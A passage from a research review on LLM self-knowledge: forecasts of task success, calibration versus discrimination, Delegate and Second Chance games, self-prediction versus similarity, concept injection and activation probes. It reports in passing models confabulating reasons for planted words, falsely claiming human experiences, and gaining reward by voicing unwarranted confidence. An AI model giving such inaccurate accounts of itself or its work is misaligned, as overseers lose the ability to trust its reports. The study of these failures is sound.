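The AUROC for predictions made before any work began was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. All three scores were higher than those for the finished repairs, although the forecaster had less information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant. Asking several models wouldn't have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three made the same prediction before the work about whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

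AUROC can make forecasts during a task look better than they are. Successful attempts often differ in length from failed ones, so a forecaster that only counts steps can seem to tell them apart. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. The AUROC was 0.78 when forecasts from every step of 64 tasks were pooled. But before its first action, the agent gave exactly 50% for every task, so those forecasts didn't distinguish the tasks at all.

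Confidence in each step is also a poor guide to success on the whole task, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Suppose an agent has a 97% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing correctly is only 54% (0.97²⁰). An agent that was perfectly calibrated about each step could still be far too optimistic about the task if it ignored how the chance of error accumulates.

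### Why calibration and discrimination move apart

Calibration can improve while discrimination doesn't, as in the earlier invented example where every forecast fell by 30 points. Claude Opus 4.5 shows something similar in a real model. Between the first quarter and the halfway point, its average estimate fell from 58% to 37%, much closer to its actual success rate of 27%. Its calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.19. (This measure groups forecasts of similar size, then averages the gap between the stated chance and the actual success rate in each group.) Over the same period, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, which is almost chance. The model had become more doubtful about nearly every task, including those it would complete. By the three-quarter point, its confidence had dropped by an average of 46 points for the successes and 38 points for the failures.

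A change of prompt can have the same effect. When Kaddour and colleagues told GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs in the finished repairs, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30. But its estimates fell by about as much for successes (11 points) as for failures (12), and its AUROC stayed about the same (0.58 to 0.55). The prompt made the model more pessimistic without helping it find the bad repairs. The same prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.5's estimates by 16 points for failures and 8 for successes, and raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. Opus may have become better at telling good repairs from bad ones, but the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

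Forecasts can also be so high that they leave little room for ranking tasks. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro put its chance of success at 99% on average, so its forecasts could hardly reflect anything it knew about which tasks were harder.

### Testing confidence without asking for it

All these studies except the one on token probabilities rely on models' reports about themselves. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids such reports because models are trained on so much human writing about uncertainty that they can produce convincing statements about themselves from memory. He instead uses a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence. An animal can skip a trial, and researchers check whether it skips the ones it would probably get wrong.

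In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or passes it to a simulated teammate, and tries to get as many right answers for the team as possible. The model first sees 50 practice questions and whether the teammate answered each one correctly. A model that can sense its own confidence should keep the questions it is likely to get right and pass the others to the teammate.

Ackerman tested 17 models on graduate-level science questions and obscure factual questions. He had already given the models the same questions without a teammate, so he knew which ones each model tended to get wrong. He calculated how closely their decisions in the game followed those earlier results. A model might also pass on a question because it looks hard to anyone, so he used partial correlations to remove the effect of other variables, including the topic, the length of the question and how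 difficult people had rated it.

Many models did better than such outward signs could explain, and newer models generally did better than older ones. But the effect was weak, with a highest partial correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

This measure is strict, because a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore also measured how evenly a model had spread its probability across the possible answers in the earlier test. An even spread suggests that the model was close to guessing. This spread predicted the model's decisions better, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

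Models often relied on outward signs of difficulty, which sometimes misled them. Several were more likely to hand a question to their teammate if it asked for a number, even though they were better than average at such questions. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever chose well enough for the team to beat its better member working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

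Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions, or between multiple-choice and short-answer questions. An interim report on the two games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, had described both differences. He expects people to be more aware of whether they know a fact than of whether they can work something out, but he has not tested people on the game.

He also compared the game with asking models how confident they were. For most models, stated confidence followed the outward signs of difficulty more closely, and the model's own uncertainty less closely, than decisions in the game did. Studies that use stated confidence, including those by Barkan and Kaddour, may therefore underestimate what models could reveal through their choices. Or models may just be worse at putting their confidence into numbers than at acting on it.

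The game might not require a model to sense its confidence, because having a strong answer ready could itself make the model less likely to pass. In another version, Ackerman had some of the models first decide whether to answer and give the answer only later. The effect was smaller but didn't disappear. He also can't rule out that developers trained some models to know which kinds of question they are bad at.

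### Anticipating one's own answer

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what its answer to a question will be, which is different from knowing that it can answer. The model sees a question it has answered before and is told that its answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. It must then give a different one. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would normally say and avoid saying it.

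Models sometimes change their answers just because a prompt's wording has changed. To control for this, Ackerman told them that their earlier answer had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong than in this control, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible improvement.

A model could change its usual answer without anticipating it, by picking an option at random, picking an implausible one or becoming more erratic in general. Ackerman checked for each of these. A model picking at random would do no better than chance on questions it had got wrong before. A model avoiding its usual answer should often switch to the option it had ranked second. If a model were becoming more erratic, it would spread its probability more evenly than before. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed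 every check on both sets of questions.

These weren't the models that did best in the Delegate Game, and Ackerman concludes that the two games measure separate skills. He also found that models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. If they were working out their earlier answers, we would expect the opposite, since a confident answer should be the easiest to predict and avoid.

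### When models underestimate themselves

Models are usually overconfident, but they sometimes underestimate themselves. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 17% success at the three-quarter point and achieved 27%. The Claude Sonnet models that Cash and colleagues tested also predicted slightly lower quiz scores than they got.

Some models act as if they were less capable than they are. In the Delegate Game, Grok 3 passed more questions to its teammate than it should have. It once passed a question to a teammate who had answered only 5 of the 50 practice questions correctly, while naming the answer it would have given, which matched its answer in the earlier test. OpenAI's models passed too few questions. Some models were reluctant to pass questions even to a teammate who had got every practice question right. Ackerman suspects that training in how to behave as an assistant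 causes some of these habits, in which case they may reflect that training more than the model's knowledge of itself.

On long programming tasks, models still underestimate their chances much less often than they overestimate them. Across all their models and methods, Kaddour and colleagues found that 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%.

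### Do the findings hold for newer models?

Stronger models tend to be less overconfident, at least among those that researchers tested in 2026. Of the overconfident models in *Blind Spots*, published in October, the strongest, GLM-5.2, had the smallest gap between its forecasts and its results, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, had the largest. The gaps were 2 to 3 percentage points wider on the harder of the two sets of tasks, because the models lowered their forecasts by less than their success rates fell.

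On the easier set, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, while the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. The small models would have done better by predicting a 50% chance of success every time, which would score 0.25. These results favour the larger model more clearly than Barkan and colleagues' results did, but they compare a leading model with very small ones, whereas Barkan and colleagues looked for steady improvement within each model family.

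Calibration also depends heavily on the task. *BAS* (2026) found almost no calibration error in leading models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. On SimpleQA, where models must recall obscure facts without answer options, every model was badly overconfident, with calibration errors of 49% to 84%. For example, a model that was 95% sure of its answers but right 11% of the time would have an error of 84%.

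This is compatible with Ackerman's finding that the type and format of the question made no significant difference. He measured whether models chose to pass on the questions they were less sure of, which depends on their relative confidence across questions, not on how confident they are overall. A model could be far too sure of every answer on SimpleQA and still be slightly less sure of the ones it gets wrong.

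There is less recent evidence on whether newer models are better at discrimination. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest AUROC, 0.64, in Kaddour and colleagues' test of predictions made before starting work. This would fit the improvement that Barkan and colleagues saw in the Claude family, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.78 includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

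## Do models have access to themselves that an outside observer lacks?

A model can forecast its results slightly better than chance without privileged access to itself, because some tasks look hard to everyone. Researchers have looked for such access by comparing how well models predict one another, and by planting a known state inside a model and testing whether the model detects it. Only a few of these experiments test whether a model has private information about its chance of success. Most test other kinds of self-knowledge, such as whether a model can predict its next word.

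### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

The debate began in October 2024 with the first version of *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025). The researchers asked models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with another country. In a separate conversation, they then asked it to continue the list. If it answered "Togo", the correct prediction was "o".

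The researchers asked for a property of the answer, such as one of its letters, because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the word "suppose" and just do the task. They also asked whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning, so they couldn't draft an answer and check it for the property.

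The main test had four steps, shown here with Llama 3.1 70B as the model to predict:

1. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question with the correct answer about Llama's own behaviour.
2. They recorded how the fine-tuned Llama behaved, since the training had changed it slightly.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples, with answers that described the fine-tuned Llama.
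4. They asked both models to predict the fine-tuned Llama on kinds of task that neither had seen in this training.

Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability can't explain the difference. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The weakest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

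Before supervised fine-tuning, models had little ability to predict their own behavior. They did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.6%. Binder and colleagues therefore showed that models can learn to predict themselves through this training. The evidence that models can do so without it, such as Ackerman's Second Chance Game, is weaker.

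The trained models also became better at estimating the probabilities of their own answers, even though their training examples recorded only the most likely answer. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer will be "a". On a task of this kind, training in self-prediction reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training in predicting another model reduced it only to 21.3.

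In a second experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, none of them hypothetical questions. They then tested it on new prompts where its behaviour had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

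Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. To predict the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it would first produce "Fuji" internally and then pick out the "u". This would fit the failures they found. The models couldn't predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also couldn't tell whether their answers would be biased towards an opinion, and the training didn't consistently improve their performance on tests of self-knowledge less like the training tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

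These failures limit what we can conclude from the experiment about capability prediction. Whether a software repair will work depends on dozens of steps and on how the program responds to them. A model that can't predict a character's name in its own story is unlikely to simulate the whole repair before starting it.

### Why similarity can look like self-knowledge

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and this alone can make it the best predictor of its own behaviour. If you ask a woman from Glasgow what people call a fizzy drink, her answer will match her own speech better than it matches a Texan's, but it will match her sister's speech just as well. Her answer and her habits come from the same upbringing, so she can answer without observing herself.

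Fine-tuning two models on the same examples doesn't remove this problem. GPT-4o and Llama were both trained on examples of Llama's behaviour, but each had to generalise to new kinds of task, and a model's earlier training affects how it generalises. Llama's predictions may therefore be closer to its actual behaviour even if it doesn't use its own internal states to make them. To separate privileged access from similarity, researchers need an outside model that is almost identical to the one it predicts.

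Song, Mahowald and Hu ran a test of this kind in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). (Song also led the paper that defines introspection by privileged access.) They compared 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers their training started from. The researchers didn't fine-tune any of the models themselves.

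They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. A model's preference between two sentences can be read directly from the probabilities it gives them as pieces of text:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English, and calculated a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its two possible replies. They averaged over both orders of the sentences, in case a model favoured whichever came first. If a model has access to its own knowledge of grammar, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than that of a nearly identical model.

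A model's answers about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than those of a near twin or another model in its family. The models judged grammar well by either measure, but their answers and probabilities were only weakly related, with correlations that never exceeded 0.25 even within one model. This analysis covered the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since easy pairs would have made every model look alike. A model's answers matched the probabilities of unrelated models slightly less well, by about 0.03. Comparing each model only with unrelated ones would therefore have shown a small self-advantage, which researchers might have mistaken for introspection.

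Song and colleagues also measured similarity directly, as the correlation between two models' ΔDirect scores. After they controlled for similarity, each model was slightly worse at tracking its own probabilities than its perfect similarity to itself would predict. They found the same pattern when models chose between two possible next words. That experiment included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no right answer could make all the models agree.

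These results show that the earlier test by Binder and colleagues lacked a comparison with nearly identical models. They don't refute that work, since its models also did poorly before training. The experiment on changed behaviour may have the same weakness, because fine-tuning that changed GPT-4o's answers could have moved its predictions in the same direction without the model observing the change. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is a null result and that larger commercial models might still show introspection. Their tests required access to the models' probabilities, which most companies don't provide.

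In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey accepts both sets of results. He agrees that models are better at modelling themselves than others, and attributes this to a model's access to the abstractions it has learned. But he doesn't think this shows that models are aware of their own processing. He would call the ability self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

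His reply settles the terminology better than the question of privileged access. A nearly identical model would have learned nearly the same abstractions, so it could make nearly the same predictions. The model's advantage over an outside observer would then depend on how different the observer is. That matters a great deal to the claim that the model is introspecting, though hardly at all to someone who only wants a good forecast.

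### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for a self-advantage in models that hadn't trained for it. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word, up to the tenth, of its reply to a prompt.
- It predicts which action it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it could reason first.
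- It reads one of its own replies and picks out which of five similar questions produced it.
- It writes indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model tries to guess the word.

The researchers chose open-ended tasks that different models answered differently, so that knowing how a typical model responds would help less. On average, models scored higher on themselves than other models scored on them (p = 0.02). But those other models were not nearly identical to the model in question, so similarity could explain this advantage too. The clue-writing task also reveals little, because almost every model scored above 90%. Models that did well on one task didn't reliably do well on another, which suggests that the benchmark doesn't measure a single ability to introspect.

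Naphade and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and compared its immediate choices, its choices after reasoning, and its predictions, made without reasoning, of what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choices were. The researchers take this as proof that models have access to their long-term behaviour.

Their own analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a simpler explanation. When they asked the model to predict its choice, it spread its attention more widely over the text than when they asked it to choose. They conjecture that this leads to a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma. A model that analyzes a dilemma more carefully should move towards the answer it would reach by reasoning, even if it uses no information about itself.

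### Planting a thought

Concept injection avoids the problem of similarity, because the experimenter creates the internal state and knows what it is. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a pattern of numbers called activations. Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude models about a word, such as "bread", and recorded their activations. He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread. He then told each model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the bread pattern to the model's activations while it read the question and answered.

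A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept, identified the concept correctly and wrote coherently. The order matters because a model injected with the concept of bread may soon start writing about bread, and it could then infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and strength of injection that worked best. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also checked whether injections made the model more likely to say "yes" in general, by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which it would normally answer "no". It didn't say "yes" any more often.

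The model often missed weak injections, while strong ones could take over its answer. After a strong injection of "dust", it reported a faint speck of dust, as though it could see one. In another trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had clearly affected its output without the model reporting it. When the prompt didn't explain that injections were possible and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it showed signs of introspective awareness in just two of 50 trials.

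Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can tell what it intended to say. He inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's side of the conversation, then asked Claude whether it had intended the word. Claude usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the word's concept into Claude's activations before the word, Claude was more likely to say it had intended the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect. Claude's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

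### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

Later work found that detecting an injection and naming the concept are largely separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, with no apparent connection to the injected concept.

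The researchers then varied the conditions for naming the concept to see whether detection changed too. When they put the concept's name in the model's earlier reply, correct naming increased more than detection did. When they stopped the injection just before the model began to answer, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often for injections at the middle and later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones.

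These results fit a model that detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. If the injection continues, it may eventually make the model say the right word. The paper compares this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection. If so, part of Opus 4.1's 20% may occur only because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it.

Some of the detections may not be genuine either. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that a different model had received a thought as to say that it had. Even at one of the layers where its answers about itself stood out, it said it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time, and it agreed in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect. Lindsey's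 unrelated questions wouldn't have revealed this bias, because it appeared mainly when the question resembled the original prompt.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects injected patterns in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They found a group of internal features, which they call gates, that make the model answer "no" by default. An injected pattern activates many other features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

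This mechanism is more complex than a simple push towards "yes". In some cases the model detected both a pattern and its exact opposite, which couldn't happen if detection depended on a single direction in its activations. But the mechanism is narrow. It signals that the activations are out of place, and naming the concept depends mostly on other layers.

The ability comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection on about 42% of trials, whether or not there had been one. OLMo's developers publish versions from each stage of training, and reliable detection appeared only after direct preference optimization, the stage that follows supervised fine-tuning. It trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. When Macar and colleagues ran this kind of training themselves, OLMo detected injections 14 percentage points more often than it gave false alarms.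 The difference almost disappeared when they shuffled the preferences.

Macar and colleagues also found that ordinary prompts don't bring out all of this ability. Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, and the researchers suspected that this also teaches assistants to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, Gemma detected injections much more often, with some false alarms. The table compares results across models. For Qwen and Llama, it gives the range across injection layers and excludes incoherent replies.

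| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | – | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54% | 1% to 14% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32% | 1% to 13% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

A small amount of training had an even larger effect. Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train a single set of numbers to add to Gemma's activations. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. They think the training mostly made the model more likely to report what it already detected. Rivera and Africa, whom they cite, fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5% of injections. So a low score on an introspection test can reflect how a model has learned to talk about itself, as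 well as what information it has.

Even if a model could reliably detect injections, it would still be unclear what it was reporting. Morris and Plunkett warn of "causal bypassing", in which an intervention produces an accurate report without acting through the internal state the report describes. They consider detection the best available evidence against this, because an injected concept such as bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. Naming the concept is weaker evidence, since the injected pattern can produce the word "bread" directly.

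Noticing a planted pattern is also very different from knowing one's limits, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Concept injection puts a model in a state it would never reach in ordinary use. A model predicting its own capabilities has to judge the ordinary states it enters when it reads a task.

### Reading one's own activations

In human neurofeedback, people see a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to recognise or control it. In a study that Lindsey reviews, Ji-An and colleagues tried something similar with language models. They gave a model examples in its prompt, each labelled according to a measurement of the model's own activations, and the model learned to label new examples correctly.

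Lindsey points out that the model may not have monitored its activations at all. If the examples with one label have similar meanings, the model could identify what they have in common from the text alone, and so could an outside observer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki and colleagues, September 2026) defines privileged access strictly enough to exclude this shortcut. Detecting an injection comes closer to meeting that definition, because the prompt is the same whether or not the experimenter has injected anything.

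### Private knowledge of one's own success

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on capability prediction. It tests whether a model's internal states predict if it will answer a question correctly, and whether they predict this better than another model's states do.

The researchers tested three models of similar size: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model read questions from three factual datasets and two mathematics datasets, and the researchers recorded its activations at the last token of each question, before it answered. They then trained probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to predict from those activations whether a model would be right. To predict Qwen's success, for example, one probe used Qwen's activations and another used Gemma's, as an outside observer. Both probes learned from the same record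 of Qwen's right and wrong answers, so the outside observer had the same behavioural data.

On the full sets, a model's own activations had no general advantage over other models' activations in predicting its success. Other models' activations worked just as well for mathematics, and for two of the three models on factual questions. When one model's activations predicted its own success especially well, they also predicted other models' success especially well, which suggests that they contained better information about the questions.

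But a tie doesn't show that a model has no private information. On the factual questions, two models were either both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. Suppose Gemma's activations contain a private signal that Gemma is about to answer correctly. Since Qwen usually succeeds on the same questions, a probe on Gemma's activations can use that signal to predict Qwen's success. This probe could do as well as one on Qwen's activations, even if Qwen's activations contain a private signal too.

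Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, without retraining the probes. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its factual accuracy about 5% better than another model's did. The advantage appeared for all three models on all three factual sets, but there was still none in mathematics. The researchers found the same overall pattern with a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

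They suggest that this difference reflects memory. Each model has learned a somewhat different set of facts, so only its own activations show whether it has retrieved the relevant one. In their measurements, the advantage on factual questions appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, as expected if the model retrieves the fact gradually. Any capable model may find it easier to estimate the difficulty of a mathematics problem from the problem itself.

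The 5% advantage overstates how much private knowledge would help in practice. It was measured on questions where the two models disagree, which nobody can identify until both have answered. These questions also put the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any signal that Gemma will succeed means that Qwen will fail. The gap requires some private information, but it doesn't measure how much better a model could predict its own results on an ordinary set of questions. On the full sets, that benefit was small or absent.

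A probe can also find information that the model never uses when it states its confidence. That would fit Moran and Whiting's finding that a model's stated confidence matches other models' performance about as well as its own. Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions in the Delegate Game, so the private signal in the activations may have little effect on what models do.

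Other studies of capability have reached different conclusions about whether this private signal exists. Binder and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence that a model was better calibrated about its own knowledge than another model fine-tuned on the same data. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xiao and colleagues in which a predictor trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as predictors built for one model. Agreement between models could have hidden a small private signal in the 2025 study, much as it did in the full datasets of *Masked by Consensus*.

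None of these probes predicted success on long programming tasks, which require both remembered facts and reasoning. A model might have private information about whether it remembers how a particular software library works. But if programming is more like mathematics, an outsider who had studied the model's record could predict its success as well as the model could.

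## Why would models know themselves less well than people do?

A language model might know itself poorly for at least five reasons, most of which researchers have tested only indirectly. Some would apply to people too, so they could explain why models misjudge themselves but not why people would do better.

### Learning to write about human minds

Suppose a model in pretraining has to continue a forum post about mental imagery that breaks off at "When I look inward, I". The right continuation depends on the author's mind. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* uses a similar example to argue that a model would gain little from examining its own activations. A human reader could predict the continuation from their own experience, because their mind works much like the author's. A model needs a good theory of people instead, and pretraining doesn't reward it for a good theory of itself.

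Pretraining text is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model learns to write such descriptions even if they aren't true of the model. This would explain why Gemini claimed to have read its elephant poem aloud. The essay adds that even a model that could introspect might not report what it found, because it has had no reason to connect the word "I" with itself.

Later training doesn't clearly correct this. Training on human preferences teaches a model what users like. Training on problems with checkable answers might reward it for detecting that an approach has failed, but it can do that by rereading its working, the same way it would check anyone else's.

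*Strangers to Themselves* provides evidence that models answer questions about themselves from general knowledge. The study ran nine behavioural tests, one of which measured how often a model abandons a right answer when a user objects, and how this varies between academic subjects. It then asked each model to predict its own rates. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04 when models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour slightly better (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still (0.35).

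These results only partly fit the pretraining explanation. They suggest that models rely on a theory of AI assistants, whereas practice at imitating people should give them a theory of people.

A model might also learn to imitate people by coming to work the way they do, and gain introspection as a result. This idea is very speculative, according to the essay. If it were true, a model should be able to report its own states before any post-training. The pretrained version of Gemma couldn't do this in the injection experiments. It reported planted thoughts just as often when there were none as when there were. A more direct test would be to remove people's descriptions of their inner lives from the pretraining text. If the model still described itself the same way, the explanation would be wrong.

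People also explain themselves with general theories, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. Their advantage is that their theories are at least about people.

### Assuming human abilities

Models may also have learned the wrong idea of what they can do. In a forum note, *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies*, Jacob Pfau argues that pretraining gives a model overwhelming evidence that whoever writes a text has good eyesight, remembers last week and can use tools reliably, so the model acts as if it had these abilities too. Pfau compares this to colour blindness, which people can have for years without noticing, until they take a test designed to reveal it. He thinks models need similar tests and training for each ability.

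Pfau claims this but doesn't test it. Gemini's result in the drawing game is what he would expect, since the model predicted it would do nearly as well as people but recognised almost nothing.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found a more general sign that models judge difficulty by human standards. They used about 4,000 problems from a mathematics competition for secondary school students, whose results show how hard people find each problem. They recorded models' activations before the models began to answer, then trained one kind of probe on them to predict how hard students had found each problem and another to predict how often the model itself would solve it. The predictions of human difficulty had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true values, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the predictions of the model's own success. One of the models,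 GPT-OSS-20B, also wrote longer reasoning for problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

Part of this difference comes from the wording of the problems. A simple statistical model given only the words in each problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, but 0.25 to 0.47 for the models' success. The models' success rates were also noisier, since the researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's from only five attempts per problem. The activations did contain information specific to the model, because the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted its failures better than the students' scores did.

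If models assume they have human abilities, they should overestimate themselves on tasks where people do better and underestimate themselves on tasks where people do worse. Their overconfidence on SimpleQA is hard to reconcile with this. Few people could recall such obscure facts, so a model that assumed it had an ordinary person's abilities should expect to fail. The explanation could still work if models have learned the narrower pattern that people who write down an answer usually know it.

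### Having no record of past attempts

A plumber who has repaired boilers for twenty years has some idea of which jobs go wrong. A deployed model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so it may fail at the same task for a thousand users without learning that it fails.

Seeing a record of their past behaviour can help models know themselves better. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, some models declined more of the bad contracts after seeing their earlier results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, showing models their own measured behaviour in other situations raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.19.

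But the same study suggests that models make poor use of such records. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same history, predicted the models' behaviour better than they predicted it themselves (0.28). The models also predicted themselves no better after reading their own history than after reading another model's, so much of what they learned from the records may have been about how assistants behave in general.

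*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for predicting whether answers are correct. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen might have had an advantage because it knew more of the answers, so the researchers repeated the test without showing the models' answers. They still found no advantage for self-prediction.

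Experience doesn't always make people good judges of their own skill. Models do get feedback during training, and in reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model can make far more graded attempts than any student. But the reward depends on whether the answer is right, so the model isn't rewarded for correctly predicting whether it will succeed.

A good test would give a model a long, accurate record of its attempts at one kind of task. If its forecasts didn't improve, the lack of a record couldn't explain why they were poor. GPT-4.1 came close to this result in the contracts experiment, where it hardly changed its forecasts after repeated failures, but it had at most eight earlier results to learn from.

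### Out-of-date descriptions and a confident tone

Text written before a model exists can only describe earlier models, and post-training then changes the new model's abilities further. A model that relied on descriptions of language models in its training data would therefore estimate its own abilities from those of its predecessors.

Out-of-date descriptions of earlier models may mislead a new model about itself, but they can't explain why models usually overestimate themselves. Earlier models were mostly weaker, so these descriptions should make a new model underestimate itself. One could test for this effect by checking whether a model's forecasts match its predecessors' success rates better than its own.

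Preference training could push confidence upwards. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models, which imitate human preferences and score an assistant's answers during training. They took two copies of the same answer and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low confidence score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. An assistant trained with such a reward model can therefore get higher scores by expressing more confidence.

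They also compared two models with and without preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the versions without it gave a wider range of confidence scores, while the trained versions gave mostly high ones.

But calibration didn't always get worse. When the researchers trained Llama3-8B with an ordinary reward model, its calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons. When Mistral-7B answered without written reasoning, its error rose in five of six comparisons, but by less than two percentage points each time.

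The fall for Llama doesn't mean that it became more modest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy with written reasoning rose from 55% to 74%, while its calibration error fell from 44% to 26%. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, then

average confidence = accuracy + calibration error

so Llama's average confidence was about 98.5% before preference training and 99.6% afterwards. Its calibration improved because it solved more problems. It was also almost certain of every answer before preference training began, which counts against preference training as the main source of its overconfidence.

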